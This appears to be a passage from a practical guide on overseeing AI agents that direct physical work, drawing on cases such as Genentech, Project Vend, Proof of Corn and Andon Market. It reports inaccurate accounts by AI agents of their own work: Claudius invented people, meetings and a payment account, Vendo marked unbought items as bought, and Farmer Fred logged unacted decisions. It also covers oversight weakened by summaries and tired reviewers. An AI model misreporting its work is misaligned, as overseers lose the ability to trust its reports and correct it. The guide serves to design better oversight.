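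*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recounts an incident, reported by Genentech, in which bubbles in a viscous protein solution caused an error. Claude retried the step with different settings in the same well (one of the small cups in a sample plate), which stirred the liquid again and produced more bubbles. The researchers had to tell Claude that the error code indicated a physical condition, and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed these instructions for the rest of the run.

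Anthropic gives a shorter account in its announcement of the standard. It says that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the errors came from foaming rather than software bugs, and that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. A company has little reason to invent a failing in its own product, so the main point seems reliable. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, also reports that Claude's first response made more foam.

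Retrying is often sensible. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the trials by the consultancy noze, reports that Claude had recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip and when it failed to detect fluid. But an error code may look much the same for a passing fault as for a well full of foam. noze adds that bubbles change the volume the robot draws up, cause false readings from its level sensors and corrupt the final optical reading. The bubbles that caused the error could therefore also spoil the measurements Claude might have used to understand it. A person looking into the well could have seen the foam.

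Agilent's *Assay development guidelines*, written for a different system, warn that mixing in a well the robot uses repeatedly can introduce bubbles, because too little liquid may be left for the programmed mixing volume. Such facts are not obscure, and Claude may well have known them but failed to connect them with the error code. If so, a project can help by including in the AI's instructions a list of the likely physical causes of each common error. It can also require the AI to have somebody look after one failed retry, before it repeats anything that stirs, heats or moves the material.

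In a similar case, TC Lab Blog reports that the smart plug on the heater in London kept crashing because it overheated. The plug's diagnostics showed an internal temperature of 85.7°C while it carried about 2,000 watts, and its thermal protection had restarted it. The crashes could easily be mistaken for a Wi-Fi problem, but a better signal would not have fixed them.

### Setting up the checks

Some checks run by themselves and others take up a person's time, so it makes sense to start with the automatic ones.

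A good first step is to measure each important quantity with two different kinds of sensor. Two identical humidity sensors in the same damp corner may drift together and give the same wrong reading. For soil, a moisture probe and a scale under the pot make a better pair, because a loose probe gives a wrong reading but doesn't change the pot's weight. When two sensors disagree, it often isn't clear which is wrong, so it's best to decide beforehand what the AI should do. It could keep to the last safe setting and ask for an inspection, for instance, but it shouldn't simply average the two readings.

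The next step is to set plausibility limits, which mark physically unlikely readings. Useful limits cover the value, how fast it changes, how long it stays exactly the same, and how many readings arrive in an hour. A limit on the hourly count would have revealed the database fault on its first day.

Limits can also compare one device with another. For example, when the housemate switched off the London radiator by hand, the software kept recording the heater as on while the room cooled. The builder later proposed a rule that if the heater has been on for 60 minutes and the temperature hasn't risen, something is physically wrong. The builder's figures support that limit, because the room warmed from 20.3°C to 21.3°C in half an hour once the radiator was back on. On a very cold night, a working heater might run for an hour just to hold the temperature steady, so the alarm should prompt someone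 to look at the radiator before assuming it has failed.

The system also needs an alarm for missing data. The London thermostat turns the heater off if the latest sensor reading is more than five minutes old because, as TC Lab Blog explains, a cold room does less damage than an overheated one. This protects the cultures from overheating, but somebody still needs to know that the readings have stopped. The alarm should run on a separate device or service that checks for a regular signal and messages a person when the signal doesn't arrive. If the alarm runs on the same computer as the sensors, one power cut can stop both.

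Unplugging things is a good way to test the alarm. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who were trying out the Model Hardware Standard deliberately created six faults, including a disconnected camera and an unreachable device. noze reports that the system blocked all six before any machine moved. Six faults are a small sample, but someone with a home project can run this kind of test in an afternoon.

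After that, schedule inspections by the operator, with the same questions each time. For the invented plant room of herbs and culture jars, the morning list could be:

1. What time is it now, and what does the wall thermometer read?
2. Is each probe fully in the soil, and is each pot in its marked place?
3. Lift the first and last pot on each shelf. Is each one light, medium or heavy?
4. Turn each jar all the way round. Is it clear, cloudy or fuzzy?
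5. What has anyone moved, added or replaced since yesterday?
6. What looks, smells or sounds different that these questions don't cover?

Each question should also include "can't tell" and "didn't look" as possible answers. Without them, a hurried operator may guess, and the AI will treat the guess as an observation. The operator can mention the flies in answer to the last question.

Finally, when a report takes judgement, the operator should write it before seeing the AI's view, so that the observation is independent of the judgement it will be used to check. The AI should also record its assessment before reading the operator's report, or its agreement won't be much evidence either. The software can save the AI's assessment, hide it until the operator submits theirs, and then show both.

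The quantum-computing company QuEra did something close to this. Claude spent 16 hours and 363 experiments tuning a laser, and reduced the error measure it was optimising from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. According to noze, the company's specialist then retuned the same laser from scratch without seeing Claude's result, and a separate instrument compared the two sets of settings. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that Anthropic reported a roughly tenfold improvement on the error measure, while QuEra reported that the laser's remaining frequency noise fell by a factor of five. Both figures may be correct, because they may describe different quantities. But the improvement looks smaller on the measure Claude wasn't optimising, so it is worth checking a measure of that kind too.

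Nobody seems to have tested how much a report written in advance improves decisions when an AI directs a person's manual work. Writing the report takes extra time and can't make up for missing expertise. A beginner would get a better check by sending a close-up photograph to an experienced grower without including the AI's opinion.

### Two soil probes that disagree

Suppose the invented room also has a long trough of basil with a moisture probe at each end. The AI asks the operator to water the trough when soil moisture falls below 18%. The operator last watered it on Sunday and visits between 8 and 9 each morning.

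| Time | Left probe | Right probe |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8:00 | 30% | 31% |
| Tuesday, 8:00 | 28% | 29% |
| Wednesday, 8:00 | 26% | 27% |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | 26% | 9% |
| Thursday, 8:00 | 24% | 9% |

Thursday's average probe reading of 16.5% is misleading because neither end of the trough is likely to be at that level. An AI that relied on the average would ask for water.

The AI can see from the table that the soil had been losing about two points of moisture a day, so ordinary drying would take nine days to produce the 18-point fall that the right probe showed in one hour. The left probe's reading is still falling at the usual rate, which suggests that this probe works. The sudden drop came during the operator's visit, so something the operator did probably caused it.

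The AI cannot infer what the operator did. They might have knocked the probe partly out of the soil, so that it now measures mostly air. In that case the right end is probably still at about 25% and needs no water. Or they might have replaced a plant and packed dry compost around the probe, in which case the low reading is correct and the new plant needs water soon. Both explanations fit the readings equally well, and more readings from the same probes may not distinguish them. The left probe can't show which is right because it measures the other end of the trough.

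The AI can ask the operator to take a spoonful of soil from beside the right-hand probe, at the depth of its tip, and describe it as dusty, crumbly, damp or wet. This is better than asking "Did you knock the right-hand probe?", which suggests an answer. Even a truthful yes wouldn't settle whether to water, because a loose probe can stand in dry compost. If the soil is damp, the operator pushes the probe back in and doesn't water. If it is dusty, the right end needs water whether or not the probe is loose. That one observation settles Thursday's decision, so the operator can check the probe afterwards.

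If the answer is "crumbly", the operator can move the left probe to the right end for a few minutes and read it there. How firmly the soil grips the probe could change the reading by a few points, but the gap between 9% and about 25% is too large for that to matter much.

### When the overseer sees only the AI's summary

The operator can dig up a spoonful of soil to check it, but an overseer in another city may see only a sentence from the AI, such as "Basil trough stable, no action needed." If that sentence is based on a wrong reading of the probes, the overseer can't tell from the sentence alone. Checking whether the conclusion sounds reasonable is a weak test, because the AI has already made sure that it does.

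A summary leaves out whatever its writer thought unimportant, which may include the clue that something is wrong. The London builder caught the database fault because Claude's log included the number 497. If Claude had written only "temperature stable over the past hour", the builder would have had nothing to question.

An account of the work can also leave out what people did. When a camera at Tetsuwan detected bubbles in a tube of reagent, the system asked an operator over the messaging service Slack to carry the sealed plate to a centrifuge and back. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* contrasts this account with Anthropic's announcement, which described the AI finding a centrifuge on the network and sending it commands. An overseer who read only the announcement wouldn't know that fixing the problem required someone in the building, or that a person had handled the sample.

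More automated review doesn't necessarily recover information lost in the summary. Meiklejohn writes in *The Machine in the Lab* that an AI running software experiments for him twice convinced him that invalid work was finished. He also describes a review system in which the wrong interpretation of the audio got through even though every check passed. His case involved no physical work, but the same thing could happen in a plant room if every check starts from the same mistaken reading.

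An overseer can't realistically read everything. Claude's detailed log in London ran to about 3.5 megabytes a day for a single room with nothing growing in it. A summary that puts the evidence beside each conclusion would be more practical. It would include the latest readings, how many there were, the period they cover, the newest photograph and the operator's report in the operator's own words. For the basil, the overseer would see 24% and 9% next to the word "stable" and have a reason to ask about it.

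The overseer should also choose a few summaries at random each week and trace them back to the original readings and pictures. The overseer has to choose them, because an AI that selects which cases to show will tend to pick those it already considers doubtful. The overseer should also occasionally ask the operator for live video of the shelves and decide where the operator points the camera.

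## Giving instructions and confirming that they were carried out

Good evidence about the basil trough is useful only if somebody then waters the basil. The operator has to see the AI's message, understand it, go to the right trough and pour the right amount, and the AI may not notice if one of these steps goes wrong. In London, for example, nobody poured the gel.

A *confirmed instruction* stays on a list of open instructions, with a deadline, until there is evidence that somebody carried it out and that it had its intended effect. Neither the AI nor the operator can remove it just by writing "done".

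### What a confirmed instruction contains

A full version has nine parts:

1. What to do: the object, the amount and the tool.
2. Why: the observation behind the request and the result the AI expects.
3. By when: a clock time, worked out from the time to harm.
4. What would make it wrong: the conditions under which the operator should stop and report instead.
5. Acknowledgement: the operator accepts or declines the job.
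6. Read-back: the operator restates the details that matter most, and the software compares them with the original.
7. Evidence of completion: a sign that the act happened, preferably one that doesn't depend on the operator's word.
8. Observed effect: a later sign that the act achieved its purpose.
9. Closure or expiry: the instruction closes when the evidence is in, or lapses at a set time if nobody has acted.

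The instruction includes a reason and stopping conditions because the person on site often knows something that makes it a bad instruction. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes an example from Andon Labs, an AI safety company that sets up small businesses for AI systems to run. Mona, the AI manager of its Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. If Mona had first sent the order to a barista with the line "wrong if the kitchen can't cook eggs", the barista could have objected before the eggs arrived.

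Pilots have long used read-back, repeating a clearance so that the controller can catch a mishearing. It works only if the person restates the instruction from their own understanding and somebody compares the two versions. An operator who taps "OK" or pastes the AI's text back has shown only that the message arrived. A better confirmation includes details the operator has to look at the tray to report, such as its label and the number of pots in it.

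Expiry also prevents the operator from doing the same task twice. Suppose the operator misses Thursday's request to water the mint, and the AI sends another on Friday. If Thursday's request is still open, a conscientious operator may water the mint twice. An expired instruction should be recorded as not done, and the AI should take a new reading before it asks again.

### One task, two instructions

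In the invented plant room, a tray of six mint pots stands on the scale. On Thursday morning it weighs 600 grams less than it did just after Monday's watering. Here is a bad instruction:

> The mint looks a bit dry. Could you water it when you get a chance, and let me know when you've done it?

The instruction "water the mint" leaves the operator to guess which mint, how much water and how soon. If the operator replies "done", the AI cannot tell whether they used a cupful or a litre, or whether they watered the tray on the scale or the mint on the windowsill.

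A good instruction for the same task takes longer to read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| What to do | Pour 100 ml of water into each of the six mint pots on tray B, using the measuring jug. |
| Why | The tray has lost 600 g since Monday. At this weight the mint usually wilts within a day. |
| By when | Today, Thursday, by 9:00. |
| Wrong if | The soil feels wet a finger's depth down, water is standing in the tray, or there are not six pots. If so, don't water. Report what you found. |
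| Acknowledgement | "Accept" or "can't do", by 8:30. |
| Read-back | Before pouring: the label on the tray, the number of pots and the amount for each pot. |
| Evidence of completion | The scale rises by 550 to 650 g. One photograph from above. |
| Observed effect | By 8:00 on Friday, the leaves are upright and the tray is slowly losing weight again. |
| Closure or expiry | Closes on Friday if both checks pass. Expires at 9:00 today if nobody has poured. |

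The scale makes this easy to check, because a millilitre of water weighs a gram. If the weight rises by only 100 grams, the operator has probably read the instruction as 100 ml for the whole tray, and the AI can ask for the rest while the operator is still in the room. The scale can't show how the operator divided the water, since 600 ml in one pot would produce the same reading as 600 ml spread across the tray. The photograph shows which pots got water, because wet soil is darker.

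Whether the task was done and whether it worked need separate checks because each can fail for a different reason. If the weight doesn't rise, the problem is with the watering. If the weight rises but the mint is still limp on Friday, the operator did the job and the AI was probably wrong about the cause. More water could then make things worse, much as Claude's retries at Genentech made more foam.

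A nine-part form is too long for every small chore, and an operator who gets twenty a day will soon fill them in without thinking. Routine watering could use a standing instruction in which only the amount changes, with the scale reading as confirmation. The full form suits actions that can't be undone or that would soon cause harm if missed. Operators also ask the AI for things, so the form has to work in that direction too.

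### Proof of Corn: 41 decisions about one question

In Proof of Corn, an attempt to have an AI grow sweet corn in Iowa, a question from the operator remained open. The entrepreneur Seth Goldstein started the project in January 2026, after the investor Fred Wilson told him that AI could write code but couldn't affect the physical world (Xu, 2026, *Can AI Grow Corn?*). The AI "farm manager", Farmer Fred, runs on Anthropic's Claude and works mostly by email, while a local farmer does the fieldwork. The plan was to sell the corn at a New York street market by 2 August.

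The agent Farmer Fred (2026) publishes a log of its own work. Between 4 and 16 June, an automatic check ran about every six hours, reviewed the inbox and the weather, and recorded a decision. The log has 50 entries for this period, of which 41 are decisions, all concerning the operator's question about the status of the monitoring equipment. The agent resolved to answer it "immediately", to prioritise it, or to address it "with concrete next steps", but all 41 entries end with "Executed: none".

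The agent noticed that something was wrong. On 10 June it decided to take the matter to the project's "governance council" and marked the decision as needing approval. Twelve hours later it made much the same decision but marked it as not needing approval. Neither entry records any action. At midday on 13 June, it wrote that its actions alone weren't resolving the issue. Six hours later it decided that no new action was needed and that it was waiting for a response from the operator, although the operator was the one waiting.

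The entries are also inconsistent about how long the question had been open. On 12 June the count went from "5+ consecutive days" to 6+, 7+ and 8+ within 18 hours. By early 14 June it was back to 5+. The agent may have been counting its own earlier entries, which it wrote four times a day, instead of checking the date on the message. A list that stored the date the question arrived would have kept the count right.

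The log doesn't show whether the farmer asked for help for two weeks without getting a reply. "Executed: none" may cover only the actions that the checking program could take by itself, and a reply could have gone out by another route, such as an email or a call from Goldstein. The field clearly leaves some things out, because the agent's posts on the social network X during the same fortnight appear only as separate entries. It is also unclear how many messages the operator sent. The agent wrote of new follow-ups on several days, but the subject line it quoted never changed. The operator may have sent several emails in one thread, or a single email that the agent reread every six hours and mistook for a new one.

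A plainer error is that all six posts, made every second day from 4 to 14 June, describe planting as still to come. The decisions repeatedly date it to 22 May, and Xu reports that the seeds were in the ground by the time she wrote her article in the spring. At one minute past twelve on 12 June, the agent noted that the corn was three weeks past planting. About 11 seconds later it posted that the soil was still too cold and that the seeds were "sitting in my truck, waiting", although it has no truck. The post of 10 June gives the same temperature as the check ten seconds earlier, so whatever wrote the posts probably received the weather but not the planting date. A shared record that read "planted 22 May", with a photograph as evidence, would have given both parts of the system the same information.

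Xu found a similar gap when she asked the agent to remove her email address, which it had published on its website. It promised three times to do so, but traces of her contact details remained. She also learned that Goldstein had not yet introduced the agent to the operator, which he blamed on "pure laziness". On 11 June, nearly three weeks after planting, the agent's task list still contained a high-priority item to introduce the two by text message. Part of the trouble may have been that nobody had set up a working channel between the agent and the operator, which no wording of the agent's decisions could have fixed.

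Nobody appears to have published whether the corn was ever harvested or sold. The variety takes 80 days, so counting from 22 May it would have been ready on 10 August, two days after the harvest target in the log and eight days after the planned sale. Even a good crop would be weak evidence of the agent's performance, since an experienced farmer can grow corn when a question about monitoring equipment goes unanswered.

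### Project Vend: invented agreements, then procedures

It is unclear what the agent in Proof of Corn failed to do. Project Vend is better documented, because Anthropic, which made the model, watched it closely and published the failures. In the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. When it needed physical work, it messaged Andon Labs staff, who came to restock the shelves. They also acted as its wholesaler, although Claudius didn't know that.

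On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius wrote that it might look for other restocking services, and claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign the contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

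Better instructions wouldn't have prevented the confusion, but they could have limited its effects. If the software had required an acknowledgement from Sarah's account before accepting an agreement with her, it would have found that she had no account. A delivery would have needed a named person to accept it. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send money to a payment account that it had made up. This is easier to fix, because a payment address should come from a fixed setting and not from the AI's memory.

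The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, a fad among the staff, and sold them at a loss. Claudius also gave generous discounts. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The announcement changed nothing in the checkout system, so keeping to the new rule depended on Claudius remembering it.

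Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the business with better tools. Several of the changes amount to parts of a confirmed instruction:

- Before quoting a price or a delivery time for a new product, Claudius had to check both with its research tools.
- A customer database kept track of orders and deliveries, so Claudius no longer had to rely so heavily on its own notes.
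- The inventory system always displayed what each item had cost.
- Claudius could set itself reminders, and could collect payment before it ordered.
- It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase.

Prices rose and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes and says it rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters". That is plausible, but better models and tools arrived around the same time, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the results don't isolate the effect of the checks.

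Adding a second AI as a manager was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which was built on the same underlying model and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash. This suggests that a scale, a receipt or a person is a better way to confirm that an instruction was carried out than another copy of the same model.

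Claudius, the AI, still made some promises it had no power to keep. When a member of staff reported shoplifting, it offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. People still did all the delivering and shelf-stacking.

Later agents from Andon Labs have still recorded work as done when it wasn't. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo dealt well with attempts to trick it and refused a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But with dozens of requests open at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time.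 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the agent does very well with one task but struggles with a hundred in parallel.

Software can prevent the fault in Vendo's notes. If an item can be marked "bought" only when the supplier's order number is in the record, an agent that loses track will leave visible gaps in the list, whereas the same lapse in free-text notes produces a list that looks complete.

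### Andon Market: the same problems with paid staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs expanded from a refrigerator to a whole shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, which sells candles, books, games and gifts under an AI manager called Luna. *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), Spider's Web's Polish summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, lists the terms as a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000 in an account, a debit card, and instructions to make a profit. Luna found the contractors, advertised the jobs, interviewed the candidates and hired two sales assistants, whom Andon Labs formally employs. The assistants open the shop, stock the shelves and watch for theft.

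Luna gives the assistants tasks over Slack. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, Luna can also ask them for photographs of the shop. A photograph is decent evidence that someone has filled a shelf or moved a display, but it doesn't help with making sure that someone turns up, the task that seems to have caused the most trouble.

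Luna at first scheduled too few people for the weekend peak and changed the plan after talking to the team. Spider's Web reports that mistakes in the rota later closed the shop for several days. A shift is an instruction that the worker can acknowledge in advance. If nobody has accepted Saturday's shift by Thursday evening, there is still time to find someone. If Luna only publishes the rota, a mistake may go unnoticed until the shop fails to open.

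Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, but they never got there because Luna put them on sale in the shop. Neither an order confirmation nor the usual check that the goods arrived would have revealed this mistake. Luna could have checked the result by asking an assistant whether the staff toilet now had covers.

Luna made rules and then didn't apply them, as Claudius did with its discount codes. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy itself but then forgot it, and somebody had to tell it to look it up. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna had given repeated warnings, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the dismissal. If a program had counted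 late arrivals and brought up the policy at, say, the third, nobody would have had to remember it.

Luna's independence is hard to judge. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that the founders stepped back from day-to-day control, but they or their colleagues helped to correct the staffing, prompted Luna about the policy and handled the dismissal. The evidence that Luna told outright falsehoods is weak. An incident database entry, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists false statements by Luna about what it had done in the shop, but an AI wrote the summary.

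The record on money is more consistent. The Ukrainian summary puts the early losses at about $13,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, a local television report from the first two weeks, says that Luna expected a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed the news site SFGate's account of a visit, under a headline describing a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. Poor follow-through can't be the only reason for the losses, because the shop stocked far too many candles and would struggle even with a perfect staff rota.

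### Proving the work to a stranger

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents hire people they have no other connection with. These people don't come back the next day as Luna's assistants do, and no one can walk in and check their work the way Andon Labs can look at Luna's shelves. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people post their skills and location, an agent finds them through a software interface and assigns a task, and they are paid in a digital currency once the work is done. The tasks on offer have included holding up a sign in a crowded place for $100, photographing something an AI would find "fascinating or confusing" for $5, reviewing a restaurant and collecting a registered parcel from a post office.

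It is unclear how much of this work anyone has done, and The Decoder thought the whole platform was probably a gimmick. The founder claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours, and more than 130 people signed up on the first night, but those figures count people who were willing to work, some of whom may never have got a job. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried the site for two days soon after its launch in February and earned nothing. That is a reason not to treat sign-ups as a measure of activity, though one person's experience doesn't show that the site had no work. It would help to know how many tasks agents have paid for, how many they rejected and how many ended in a dispute.

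Though a gimmick, it shows that evidence is much easier to believe when it comes from someone in ordinary employment. An operator who sends yesterday's photograph of the mint will probably be found out by the weekend, when the mint wilts, but a stranger who fakes a picture of the sign can keep the $100 and never deal with that agent again. The worker, in turn, risks not being paid for real work, because payment comes afterwards and the AI may misread a genuine photograph.

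How well an agent can check the work depends on the task. The parcel is the easiest to check because the postal service keeps its own record of when somebody collected it, though that record doesn't show that the parcel reached the right person. For the restaurant review, a receipt proves that someone paid for a meal but not that the opinion is honest. The $5 photograph is itself what the agent asked for, but it may be old or made by an image generator.

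The sign is harder to confirm because the agent can't see the street. At the agreed time, it could send a random word and ask for a short video in which the worker adds the word to the sign and then turns slowly to show the crowd. A video from the day before wouldn't contain the word. Someone with good video-generation software might still fake it, so for anything expensive the agent would need to pay a second person to check on the spot, and that person could be colluding with the first. For a $5 task, the checking would soon cost more than the work, so it makes sense to accept that some payments will go to people who did nothing.

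## When the AI should call a person, and how often

An AI that directs physical work faces a similar choice each time it could *escalate* a case, which means passing it to a person instead of deciding alone. Escalation takes the person's time, and it prevents a loss only if the AI was about to get something wrong and the person notices.

The AI must always call a person about some decisions. In the invented plant room, the owner has to approve throwing a batch away, however confident the AI is. For other decisions, the AI can weigh the burden of a call against the loss it might prevent.

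### What a call is worth

The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the AI's choice is wrong
- *h*, the chance that the person would put a wrong choice right
- *L*, the loss if a wrong choice stands
- *c*, the cost of the person's attention.

If the AI goes ahead alone, the expected loss is p × L. If it calls, the loss occurs only when the AI is wrong and the person fails to correct it, which comes to p × (1 − h) × L, and the project also pays c. Calling is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than p × (1 − h) × L + c. This simplifies to:

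p × h × L > c

Suppose a mistake would ruin a shelf of cultures worth £400, and a call takes ten minutes of a person's time at £24 an hour, so c is £4. If the person would correct four mistakes in five, h is 0.8. The AI should then call whenever its chance of being wrong is above £4 ÷ (0.8 × £400), or 1.25%.

If the same person is overloaded and would correct only one mistake in five, h falls to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 5%. For a decision with a 3% chance of being wrong, a call to the rested person costs £4 and prevents an expected loss of £9.60. A call to the overloaded person costs the same but prevents only £2.40, so the AI should go ahead alone. The project then bears an expected loss of £12 on that decision, compared with £6.40, including the call, when the person is rested.

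The value of h also depends on whom the AI calls. The operator can put a finger in the soil, so h may be high for a question about watering. The owner in another city may be more experienced but can see only the photographs.

The formula assumes that a person never turns a right decision into a wrong one, but a remote helper apparently did so on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary record from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty driverless Waymo taxi stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent the helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

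To allow for such cases, let e be the chance that the person overturns a right choice and causes the same loss L. The AI should then call only if p × h × L is greater than c + (1 − p) × e × L. If e is 1%, the threshold for calling a rested person roughly doubles, from 1.25% to 2.5%. This matters most when the AI is usually right, because in nearly every call the person could then overturn a right choice.

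### Why the AI's own estimate of error may be wrong

The AI can estimate p, but the estimate may be inaccurate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that language models often misstate their confidence. With a threshold of 1.25%, a small misstatement can change the decision. An AI that puts its chance of error at 1% when it is really 4% will not call the person when it should.

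Correcting the figure from experience takes many decisions. An AI with a true error rate of 1.25% makes one mistake in 80 decisions on average. It would take about 240 decisions in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.25%. A plant room with five decisions a day would need 48 days to reach that number, and the count would have to start again if the model changed.

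An AI's mistake and its confidence can also have the same cause, and the AI is then least likely to call a person when it most needs one. When Claude treated the foam at Genentech as something another attempt would fix, any estimate of its own error would have come from the same misunderstanding.

For this reason, a project should list events that trigger a call however confident the AI is. Examples include two sensors that disagree, a reading outside its plausible range, a failed retry and a task the AI has never directed before. Ordinary software can detect most of these events without the AI.

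The project can also record the AI's estimates and compare them with what happened. If the AI gives each of 200 decisions a 2% chance of being wrong and 14 turn out to be wrong, the real chance is about 7%, and the software can correct the estimates before it applies the threshold. Somebody also has to check decisions the AI made without calling a person. Otherwise the record will leave out the AI's confident mistakes, and its estimates will look better than they are.

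### A reviewer who gets tired

Each call may make the person worse at answering the next one, which is a reason not to lower the threshold and call about everything when p is uncertain. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) simulates this effect with software agents whose riskier actions wait for a person's approval.

The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should not happen at all. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a cut-off went ahead and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, so a lower cut-off sent the reviewer more actions.

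The reviewer catches every dangerous action for a set number of reviews, which Turan calls the capacity. After that, each further review reduces the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum after 65 reviews. Dangerous actions can therefore get through either because the scoring lets them pass or because the tired reviewer approves them.

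| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating every action let more danger through than escalating about two-thirds of them. Turan also hid one harmful action behind a series of routine ones, using a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the system escalated 88% of the routine actions, a series of 50 was enough to give the harmful action a 40% chance of approval. When it escalated 26%, the reviewer still caught the harmful action until about 100 routine ones came before it.

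No people took part. Turan states that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence that they do. It shows what the assumption implies when the scoring is imperfect. The percentages should not be applied to a plant room either, because the actions were deliberately difficult and two-thirds of them were dangerous.

The model also leaves out rest. Its simulated reviewer never recovers after passing the limit, whereas an operator who answers four questions a day can recover overnight. With a capacity above 125, the reviewer would have caught everything, and escalating every action would have been the safest policy. The result therefore matters as a warning when the number of calls is large compared with what the person can handle, and it gives a small project no reason to avoid its four questions a day.

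Where tiredness does matter, a call costs more than £4. Suppose the person is past the limit and each call lowers h by 0.02 for the next ten calls, each of which concerns a decision with an expected loss of £12. An extra call then adds an expected £2.40 in mistakes that the person will miss later.

### Limits from industrial alarms

Refineries and chemical plants have had this problem for decades, because a single fault can set off hundreds of alarms. Two widely used documents set limits on the number of alarms per operator: EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation in the United States.

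EEMUA 191 treats a long-term average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 similarly treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and recommends that a plant spend less than about 1% of its time in one.

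These limits are based more on industrial experience than on controlled experiments, but they concern real operators, unlike Turan's capacity figure. They also limit the rate of alarms, whereas Turan's model limits the total, so they allow for some recovery between alarms.

The AI should call a person about a plant room far less often than alarms sound in a control room, because a control-room operator is on duty to deal with alarms and can often do so from the same chair. If each call takes ten minutes, one call every ten minutes would fill all 24 hours of the day. A more useful limit is based on the time the person has. Someone who can spare an hour a day can take six such calls.

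The AI uses that hour for compulsory calls first. It can then rank the remaining cases by p × h × L and call about them in that order until the hour is full. If the hour regularly runs out before the AI has called about cases well above the threshold, the project has too little human attention for its workload. It can find another person or grow fewer plants. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue but would not make the decisions safer.

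ISA-18.2 also reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the operator. Applying this rule to an AI's messages would remove many of them. "Humidity is 61% and stable" belongs in a daily summary because it requires no action from the operator.

### Whether help can arrive in time

Even a correct answer prevents harm only if the person has time to notice the message, understand the situation, travel to the room and do the job before the harm occurs.

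Suppose the heater in the plant room jams on, and the cultures can stand the heat for two hours:

| Step | Typical evening | Slow evening |
|---|---|---|
| AI detects the problem | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Operator notices the message | 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Operator understands the situation | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Operator travels to the room | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Operator unplugs the heater | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
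| Total | 1 hour 25 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |

On a typical evening there are 35 minutes to spare, but if the person responds slowly, the cultures die. A project should plan for slow responses, and can find out how long they take by sending a few test messages at awkward hours.

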